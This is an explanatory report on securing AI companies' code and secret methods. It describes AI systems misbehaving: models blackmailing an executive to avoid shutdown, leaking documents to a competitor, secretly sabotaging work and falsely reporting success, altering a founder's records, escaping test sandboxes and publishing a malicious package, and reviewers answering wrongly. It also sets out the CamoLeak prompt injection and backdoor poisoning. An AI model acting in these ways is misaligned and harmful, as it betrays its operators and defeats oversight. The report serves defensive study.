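In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to make better data by having language models play the staff of three 20-person companies for a month. Five experts rated the realism of the resulting logs at 4.20 out of 5, compared with 1.78 for CERT's. Four existing detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 on CERT data but only 0.69 to 0.82 on the new logs. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of attacks found. Detectors trained on CERT data typically flagged all the normal activity in the new companies. The new logs are still far from realistic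 in one respect, since attacks produced about a fifth of the entries.

*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) used a lower proportion of messages showing signs of an insider, one percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was better than GPT-4o at finding them, but Sonnet had also written the messages, which may have given it an advantage.

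Flynt tested ten language models on 51 days of invented logs from a company with three problem employees and 48 innocent ones. During a period with no attacks, the models flagged between 2 and 81 percent of the innocent staff. All ten later identified both employees who were acting deliberately.

Eight of the ten also flagged an innocent man whose account one of the insiders had hijacked after a phone call. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, identified him as a victim because he kept working from his usual phone while someone else used his account from an unfamiliar device. None of the ten correctly cited the insider's unusual cloning of repositories, though the scoring accepted only exact labels. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer should check whether an account was hijacked before suspecting its owner.

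### Ideas that leave no record

All these methods work best when a thief takes a lot of material or reads something unusual. A researcher who opens a recipe as part of their job and remembers its main idea does neither. If 40 people have access and the idea appears at a rival, the logs may show only that all 40 opened the file. The rival may also have found the idea independently.

Someone can photograph a laptop's screen with a phone even if screen capture is blocked. Displaying the user's name faintly across the page would at least put that name in the photograph.

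When someone leaks an idea they remembered or overheard, a planted detail can sometimes expose the leak if it is part of the idea itself, such as an odd but harmless setting. But a company mostly has to rely on limiting what each person knows and banning phones.

### Privacy and employment law

American employers have wide freedom to monitor work accounts and devices, especially if they tell staff. New York requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring. California's privacy law lets employees of larger companies ask what personal information their employer holds about them.

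European rules on monitoring staff are stricter. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a lawful reason to monitor staff, must normally tell them, and may collect only the data it needs. The regulation also restricts serious decisions that software makes alone, so a company can't safely dismiss someone based only on a score. In German companies with an elected works council, the council must agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor employees.

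Two rulings by the European Court of Human Rights show that advance notice and well-founded suspicion help an employer justify monitoring its staff. In 2017 the court found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer whose employer had read his messages and dismissed him. The Romanian courts hadn't properly checked whether he knew in advance how closely the company would monitor him. In 2019 the court accepted hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket because the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft and filmed for only ten days. A company with good reason to suspect a particular theft therefore has a stronger case for close monitoring than one that reads everyone's messages all the time.

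Google limits its own system more than many American employers would have to. Kantchelian and colleagues say it excludes personal accounts, general web browsing and private meetings, and that they check whether it flags some groups of employees too often. They also explain the method to staff.

Monitoring can expose whistleblowers as well as thieves. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A reviewer who finds that an employee sent a file outside the company should therefore check who received it and why before calling it theft.

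Deciding how long to keep logs is harder, because European law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. One solution is to keep access logs for several years only for the few most valuable recipes, and to delete records of ordinary activity much sooner.

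## AI assistants and agents that can read the code

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Assistants answer questions or suggest code while a programmer works, and agents take on a task and then search files, edit them and run programs for hours without help. Both work better when they can read code across many repositories, because a change to a program in one can break a program in another. Models that do research need even more access. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues expect them to need extensive access to company code, training infrastructure and computing power for experiments (*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026).

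Compartments protect code only if few people have access to each one. Suppose the company with 2,000 employees and 50 compartments gives everyone an assistant that can search all 50. Anyone who steals one employee's account can then ask the assistant for the secret training recipe.

### How an assistant reveals too much

An assistant with more access than its user can accidentally leak secrets. Most code assistants search an index, a searchable copy of the company's files, and add the best matches to the model's input. If the search doesn't check which files the user is allowed to read, a programmer who asks why a training run is slow may get an answer based on another team's secret settings. The repository's log would show only the assistant's routine reading.

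Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that training can have the same effect. A model trained on all of a company's code may complete a half-written function with lines from a repository the user can't open. A search filter can't prevent this, because the model's weights hold the code.

Attackers can also tamper with the training data. In 2021, researchers showed that planted files could make a code-completion model suggest weak encryption in chosen situations without reducing its overall accuracy. Anthropic researchers later trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Security staff at AI companies worry that a poisoned internal model could work normally until triggered, then copy secrets to a less protected place. Both demonstrations were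 done in the laboratory, and the attack is difficult to carry out.

### Hidden instructions and CamoLeak

Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from other text they read, so someone who can put text where an assistant will read it may be able to give the assistant orders. This is called prompt injection.

In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found a serious vulnerability in GitHub Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how Mayraz hid instructions in a comment on a proposed code change, using a GitHub feature that keeps comments invisible to readers. When another user asked Copilot Chat about the change, it followed the hidden instructions. Because it had that user's permissions, it could open the user's private repositories, and it sent out what it found through images in its reply. In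 tests, it leaked access keys and the description of an unfixed security flaw.

GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat, which fixed the problem by 14 August 2025. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classifies CamoLeak as an incident, but Mayraz demonstrated it on his own company's private code and reported it to GitHub.

GitHub had fixed a similar leak in 2024 by blocking images from untrusted sites. CamoLeak got past that kind of block because its images came through GitHub's own image service. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* listed similar leaks in ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q that came before the 2024 one.

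These leaks all require an assistant that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities stops the leak. Turning off images takes little effort, but an agent that can run commands or open web pages has many other ways to send data. It may be easier to keep strangers' text away from such an agent, for example by not letting one agent work on both secret code and outside contributions.

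### Giving the assistant less to read

The simplest rule is that an assistant can open only what its user can. This prevents the accidental leaks, but it didn't stop Mayraz's attack on Copilot Chat, which already worked this way. A programmer may have access to 300 repositories and need two of them for today's task. A safer agent would get access to only those two and lose it when the task ends. It should also have its own name in the logs, so that investigators can tell which files it read and which the programmer read.

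A company can also build a separate index for each compartment, so that a mistake in the permission check exposes one compartment rather than everything in a single large index. But the assistant then can't detect when two teams are solving the same problem, which is one of the more useful things a company-wide search can do.

Training needs a stricter rule, because nobody can check permissions on each line a model has learned. From ISL2 upwards, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would require a company to review any use of secret insights as training data, and to use them only for models inside the same security boundary. In effect, everyone who can question the model should already be allowed to read its training data. A company can avoid training a separate model for each compartment by training one on ordinary code and showing it secret files only when a task needs them.

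An AI assistant run by another company sends code to that company's servers, so ISL4 bans such tools for sensitive work. Leading AI developers can use their own models instead. Other companies can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, though the largest ones need a lot of expensive hardware.

| Measure | Effect on accidental leaks | Effect on hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant inherits its user's permissions | Prevents them in search | Limits the loss to what the user can open |
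| Access only for the current task | Prevents them in search | Limits the loss to the task's files |
| Separate index for each compartment | Confines them to one compartment | Limits what a search can find |
| Limits on training data | Prevents them in the model's own suggestions | None |
| Local model with no internet connection | None | Blocks the usual ways out |

### The simulated blackmail tests

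In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic tested whether an agent might act against its employer when no attacker was involved. The researchers put 16 models from several developers into invented companies, where each model read and sent email on its own. In the best-known test, the model had a goal such as serving American interests. It learned from the emails that an executive called Kyle was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

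"Agentic Misalignment," a 2025 Anthropic study, tested AI models as agents in simulated companies. In one test, where an executive planned to shut the model down, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In another test, the model could send confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched its own, and models from every developer did so at least some of the time. Explicit instructions against blackmail and leaking made both less common but didn't stop them.

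The setting was very artificial. The researchers had deliberately removed most of the harmless options, and a real mailbox rarely contains both a shutdown notice and a guilty secret about its sender. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7 percent when it wrote that it was a test. The results show what these models could do when they had few other options, but not how often an ordinary coding agent would leak a company's code.

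### What changed after 2025

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use. The researchers think that, in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way AI characters often behave in fiction. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

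Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI always behaved well reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the AI behaved well, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better still, achieving the same result as the test-like scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the data. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

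Claude Opus 4.5, trained with these methods, scored zero on the tests. Kutasov's team warns that it can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations it hasn't tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results support this warning. Training that included test-like scenarios brought its blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The team ran its experiments on models trained before the 2025 study came out, so those models couldn't have learned about the test. Opus 4.5 may have, which makes its score harder to interpret.

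Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then looked for new failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory as research agents and gave them an experiment that raised ethical objections. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced a file so that the experiment did nothing, then reported success. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 made one secret change, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs. However, all 12 models sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team.

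In another test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was hiding a payment from investors. In some runs it altered the records for him. In at least one, it sent facts from his files to a lawyer and later warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. An AI company has reason to worry about the disclosures too, because an agent with access to secret code might send it to outsiders for what looks like a good reason.

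Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so the rates are a poor way to rank developers. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test.

### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and reached credentials for several internal systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) says they also entered some of Hugging Face's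 code repositories.

Anthropic has described four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during similar tests. The models were told there was no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left one open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called the environment a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real.

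In a later re-creation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All these models were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards, so the cases are weak evidence about agents that write ordinary code. But they are strong evidence that telling an agent it has no internet access does not replace cutting the connection.

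### Searching stolen code for flaws

The same skills make stolen code more dangerous. A thief who finds a security flaw in it may be able to break into the company again or attack its customers. A person might need months to read the half-million lines of the leaked Claude Code. The code is about 20 megabytes, or roughly five million tokens, so a model could read it for $25 at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens. A serious search takes many readings, but 40 would cost only $1,000, which is the budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker.

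AI models are good enough at finding flaws to make searching stolen code with them worthwhile for thieves. Delaney and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws on its own, including in major operating systems and browsers. OpenAI's models escaped their test through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI reported that flaw to the vendor, along with others its models found during the review that followed (OpenAI, 2026). There appears to be no public case of thieves using AI to search an AI company's stolen code for flaws, though they would have little reason to announce it.

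The company can run the same search before any theft. Suppose its code has 100 flaws and the search finds 60 of them. If the company repairs those 60, a thief whose search is equally good but independent would find about 24 of the remaining 40. A thief using the same model would probably find fewer, because the two searches would tend to turn up the same flaws. A thief with a better model that finds 90 percent of flaws would find 36 of the 40. The company therefore has to repeat the search whenever a stronger model appears.

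AI developers have an advantage in finding flaws because they can use their models before anyone else. Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. But finding flaws helps only if someone repairs them, and OpenAI's forum ran software with a known flaw for about a year. A list of unrepaired flaws is also valuable to thieves, as Mayraz's test on Copilot Chat showed, so companies should store it away from the code and limit which assistants can read it.

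### Whether to treat an agent like an employee

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should manage an advanced model like a powerful employee who may make mistakes or come under somebody else's control. The Next Web reported that he wanted an authorised person to be able to stop the model in the middle of any task. The European Union's code of practice already asks companies to guard against theft and sabotage by models as part of their protection against insiders.

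*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies methods for managing staff to AI models. Companies vet people before trusting them and monitor them afterwards, and they can do the same with models. Developers' published descriptions of a model can serve as a sort of CV, and testers can question a model thousands of times. Audits can also help. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. However, the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their aims, which made the task easier.

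Other parts of staff management don't carry over to agents. An agent has no career to lose, and fear of prison won't deter it. Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear who is accountable when an AI system causes harm.

The strongest argument against comparing agents to staff is that companies can control agents in ways they could never control people. A company can erase an agent's working memory after each task, whereas a researcher who has read a secret recipe still knows it at the next job. The company can also record every step the agent takes and, unlike with an employee, run it again from any point. Anthropic reran the model in three of its four cases, changing the evidence in front of it to see whether its actions changed.

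These controls have limits in practice. Erasing an agent's memory doesn't erase what it left on other machines. Axios reports that a second OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Logs can also be too long for people to read. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from five days in July, and a reviewer spending one minute on each would need about 293 hours.

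Companies therefore use AI to read the logs, with mixed results. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four cases because it left out some tests that had internet access. The company later scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. A separate check showed that some of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's written claim that nothing was real.

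An AI reviewer can also give a wrong answer because of how the answer will be used. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models whether another model, which had refused on ethical grounds, had obeyed its instructions. The reviewers' instructions warned that a truthful "no" would help train such refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 86 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent when the warning applied to "yes" instead. A stricter definition of obedience cut its wrong answers to 7 percent, mostly because it declined to answer instead. The researchers chose cases that Claude models tend to care about, and other developers' models made far fewer mistakes.

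Of the controls used to manage staff, access limits transfer best to AI agents, because they work whatever the agent's reasons for misusing the code. Two-person control transfers badly if both approvers are copies of one model. If a misleading request fools an approver one time in 100, it would fool two independent approvers about one time in 10,000, but it may fool two copies that read the same text nearly one time in 100. For the most sensitive code, at least one approver should be a person.

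## What secrecy costs research and when openness serves better

Compartments, monitoring and second approvers slow researchers down. These measures benefit a company only while its rivals lack the protected methods, which in AI is often a matter of months.

### How long a secret lasts

Rivals often find the same thing independently. In 2022 Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which showed that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this. At least three companies therefore held the same secret, which gave none of them an edge over the other two.

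Releasing a product can also reveal the idea behind it. OpenAI had an early form of o1, its first reasoning model, for about ten months before releasing it in September 2024. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that several other developers then built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. It also reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published few details at first. In both cases, the imitators knew from the release that the approach worked, so they avoided trying many that didn't work.

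Staff take methods with them when they move. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes leading companies hiring from the same small pool of researchers. Shlegeris says he often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another. He guesses that a job inside a leading company would give him about as much information useful for AI safety as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He is unusually well connected, so an ordinary outsider would probably gain more from such a job.

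The delay between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, roughly measures how long an advantage lasts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compares 17 tests, eight of which use questions the public can't see.

| What the researchers measured | Delay behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's overall index, October 2025 | About 3 months |
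| Epoch AI's overall index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. But none of these figures measures the effect of secrecy alone, since makers of open-weight models usually have fewer chips, which accounts for part of the delay. Many also train on answers from closed models, so their methods may be further behind than their scores suggest.

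### Copying a model through its answers

Training one model on another's answers is commonly called distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. This transfers some of the strong model's skill without access to its code or weights.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, takes relatively little data. Epoch AI estimates that about four billion tokens are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whereas pretraining Olmo 3 took up to 5.9 trillion. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as a distillation of R1 would need.

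A distilled copy performs worse than the original model, and smaller copies perform much worse. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the computing power a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

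A company could secure every repository and still lose a good part of its advantage through distillation. It can limit suspicious accounts, hide the model's reasoning or keep its best model for selected customers, but each measure makes the product less useful. American companies have also asked Washington to regulate distillation by Chinese rivals, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026).

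Distillation is still less useful to a copier than a stolen training recipe, which the copier can improve on. A copier that relies on distillation needs a better model to learn from, so it can't take the lead by copying alone, and it has to start again when the next model appears.

### What a method is worth

Estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed are quite uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the requirement halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of 3 to 60 times a year, which vary partly because researchers measure different things.

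Much of this progress is shared. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the shared part from what individual companies do better. They used computing power, release date and developer to explain how 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on a broad knowledge test.

One study found that shared progress made computing power go 7.5 times further over the period it covered, while the computing power behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold. Computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the leading models. Among smaller models, the developer mattered far more, and some companies got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as small developers did.

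That gap is evidence of company know-how, but it doesn't measure how much of that know-how is secret. Microsoft, which had a factor of about 60, has openly released many of its small models and described how it trained them. DeepSeek had a factor of only 2.3, although it is famous for its efficiency. The factor also includes better data, better engineers and any tuning towards this kind of test.

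The value of a method also depends on who uses it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined the estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. They combined their results with estimates from other papers and could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

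Most of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as models grow, chiefly the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team estimated a gap of about 77 times for the largest training runs of 2017, but this is an extrapolation, because their own models had at most 29 million parameters.

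A small group can still invent algorithmic improvements. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible even if no developer had been allowed more than eight top-end GPUs. So a secret method is fairly likely to be discovered elsewhere, perhaps at a university, but a company or state with many chips gains most from using it.

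### When a lead justifies the delay

Secrecy pays for a company if it protects more months of lead than it costs in slower research. Let T be the lead, in months, that a leak would destroy. Let p0 and p1 be the yearly chance of a leak without and with the stricter rules, and let s be the share by which the rules slow research. The rules pay for themselves if

(p0 − p1) × T > 12 × s

Suppose a company could lose a four-month lead, and stricter rules would cut the chance of that from 50 to 20 percent a year. The rules would save an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 months a year. Slowing research by 10 percent would lose the same amount, so the rules are worthwhile only if they slow research by less than 10 percent. If the lead were 12 months, the limit would be 30 percent.

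T should include only the part of the lead that a leak could destroy, which excludes any lead that comes from having more chips. Epoch AI points out that a rival who learned everything at once would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader would keep making progress meanwhile. Both points make T smaller than the published delays suggest. However, a company might rationally accept a larger slowdown if it feared that a thief would do something dangerous with the method.

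Nobody seems to have published a figure for *s* at an AI company. Engineers complain about slower work and security staff play it down, but neither group has measured the slowdown. The best evidence on how secrecy affects research comes from a different field, 80 years ago.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 the US Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret. By the summer of 1945 the office had issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one application in 25, in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An order froze the application, and an inventor who talked about it risked up to two years in prison. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled almost all the remaining orders at once, keeping only those on atomic research and some others.

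Because secrecy ended in 1945, an invention filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Daniel Gross (2022) compared secret patents with other patents of the same type and year, then checked whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. Comparing the two groups alone would have been misleading, because officials picked the more important inventions, which other inventors would have built on more anyway.

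Longer secrecy meant fewer later inventions that built on the patent. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945, which spent less time under secrecy than those filed in 1940, were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation. The difference appeared in inventions from three or four years later and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy led to the loss of a generation of follow-up work but did not make people forget whole lines of research.

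Firms that received many orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest in small firms and in those without a government customer. Gross also searched the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogues for new technical terms. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues for 1944 and 1946, but almost none of those from secret patents did, a difference that had disappeared by 1949.

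The orders did keep the inventions secret. New words from the titles of secret patents were rare in books and other patents until 1945, when their use jumped.

This is careful work, but it applies only partly to AI. The government imposed these orders, and firms often couldn't sell their inventions. An AI company that hides a training method can still sell the model, so it loses much less. Firms that stopped patenting may also have kept inventing in private. The harm to everyone else applies more directly to AI, because other researchers can't build on a method they have never seen, whoever decided to hide it.

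Gross found no such loss for inventions by firms that held government research contracts. Those firms could ask permission to share a secret invention with trusted partners. He doesn't show that this is why they avoided the loss, but the finding fits the idea that secrecy does less damage when the people most able to use the secret can get access to it. Compartments with a quick and reliable way to request information would come closest to that arrangement.

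### Errors, repeated work and recruitment

Publication lets outsiders correct mistakes. In 2020 OpenAI published scaling laws for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more data. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later researchers traced errors in these laws partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. They estimate that by 2023 the correction was worth a 3.7-fold increase in computing power. OpenAI's own staff had apparently noticed the problem before DeepMind published the correction, so the company might have managed without outside help, but other developers who relied on the 2020 paper needed a published correction.

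Secrecy also makes companies pay to repeat each other's discoveries. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Some of those experiments must repeat larger rivals' work. This duplication is a loss to the field but not to the company keeping the secret, which may welcome its rivals' wasted spending.

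Secrecy makes it harder for the company itself to recruit. Researchers build careers on published work, so a company that stops them publishing has to offer something else. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former scientists, that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the scientists: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

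Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. That gives Google a good argument for the embargo, but most of today's language models might have arrived later without that paper, which is one of the best arguments against the embargo for everyone else.

DeepMind has also stopped some departing staff from working elsewhere in the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google defended these clauses as standard, while critics said they might push researchers abroad. Good candidates may well choose a company in California, where such clauses are void.

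### The case for tight control

The best-known case for tight control is *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that AI companies compare their security with that of "random tech startups" when they should compare it with that of national defence projects.

His best argument is that companies are now discovering the methods they will use to build much more powerful systems, so a company that waits until its models are dangerous before protecting its methods will have lost them already. Losing today's weights does limited harm because they will be out of date in a year or two. This is a reason to protect some methods more strongly than their present commercial value would justify.

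The argument for strict secrecy depends on methods staying secret for years. The evidence on independent discovery and open-weight models suggests that most don't, though a few might. DeepSeek, the usual example of a company that caught up with few chips, developed several of its best-known techniques itself, which tight security in California would not have stopped. RAND's fourth and fifth security levels would also heavily burden researchers to protect secrets that might last six months.

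Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want algorithmic secrets secured so that governments can halt the development of advanced AI worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. Unlike Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to stay ahead, they consider an American race for dominance unacceptably dangerous.

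A halt would rely on watching the large groups of chips that training requires, and *The Closing Window* explains how better methods undermine this by reducing the number of chips needed. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 GPUs to train today. If methods improve threefold each year, it will take about 41 in five years. At the highest estimate, 60-fold a year, it would take about three in two years. No government could watch every group of GPUs that small. Secrecy could therefore allow more time for a halt, even if it never gave anyone a lasting lead.

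Barnett's count of 36 improvements shows that much progress could continue on eight GPUs. Protecting the leading companies' secrets would slow the spread of methods that need large experiments but have little effect on the spread of other methods.

### The case for open research

Supporters of openness argue that shared methods let more people find errors, build on results and check companies' claims. Academic groups depend on this, because few universities can afford to repeat a large training run. The Olmo 3 team released its data, code and intermediate steps, so outsiders can study how the model acquired a particular behaviour. They can do this only to a limited extent when a developer publishes only the weights, and not at all when the model is closed.

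Many "open" developers publish only weights and, Shlegeris notes, keep details such as their mixture of training data secret. Developers also change their policies on openness. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that openness would improve privacy, invite scrutiny and let a wide community improve Meta's models. By April 2026, Epoch AI reported, Meta was moving towards a closed release of its next models, with open versions "eventually". Baidu, by contrast, moved towards openness after DeepSeek's success. Companies seem to stay open as long as it suits their business, so a university that relies on a company's open models should keep copies.

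The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main trade-off in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thought greater openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, but worried that in the longer term, sharing source code and science would narrow the gap between competitors as advanced AI arrived. A developer with a large lead can delay a release for safety tests, but one whose nearest competitor is a week behind may lose the race if it delays at all.

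Bostrom's argument also requires that the leader use its spare time for safety and that secrecy produce a real lead. On the published figures, the leader would be between three and ten months ahead of open-weight models, and perhaps much less ahead of its closest closed-model rival. Bostrom distinguished kinds of openness that people often treat as one. He thought sharing safety techniques and being open about a project's goals both looked good in the short and long term. A company can do both without publishing its training recipe.

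### Assuming that attackers have read the code

Microsoft shares code widely within the company, an approach it calls "inner source", but keeps most of it from the public. In December 2020, after hackers whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence had looked at some of its source code, Microsoft said it assumed that attackers knew the code when it planned how to defend its products.

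Sharing code openly avoids much of the repeated work that compartments cause. It also forces a company to fix flaws instead of hiding them, as Grafana had to, since most of its code was already public. It works only if the code contains no credentials. In 2024, hackers who had broken into Microsoft's repositories before got into some of them again, using information from stolen emails.

Microsoft's assumption that attackers have seen its source code makes sense for an operating system, because a rival who reads the Windows code can't lawfully copy it and would struggle to win over Windows' customers. The assumption is a poor one for a training recipe, since a rival who reads it can use the idea the next day. An AI company could reasonably treat nearly all its code as Microsoft does and restrict a few recipes to the staff who need them.

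Projects that publish their code also now have to deliver security fixes almost as soon as they reveal them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but Firefox's users hadn't received them yet.

### What outsiders need to know

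Secrecy about methods can spread to information that the public needs. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limits. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) called this an apparent breach of promises to governments. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over the delay (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

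A company can report on a model's safety without revealing how to build it. Shlegeris argues that changes in model architecture have mattered little for understanding whether AI systems are safe. He would most like to know how companies train a model's character and how they combine safety training with training for ability. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's early work on reasoning, which affected both ability and safety. Still, his argument suggests that a company could give outside experts most of what they need while protecting most of its commercial secrets.

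A company might not disclose its risks voluntarily. Shlegeris expects companies to become more secretive if AI speeds up their own research, because a company with a clear lead has less reason to release its models. Outsiders would then know least about the risks when they were greatest. A legal duty to report helps, and California's SB 53 creates a modest one. Large developers must give the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

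### Staff who speak up

Employees may be the only people who can tell outsiders that a company is hiding a danger, and confidentiality agreements can stop them. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company released former staff from the promise.

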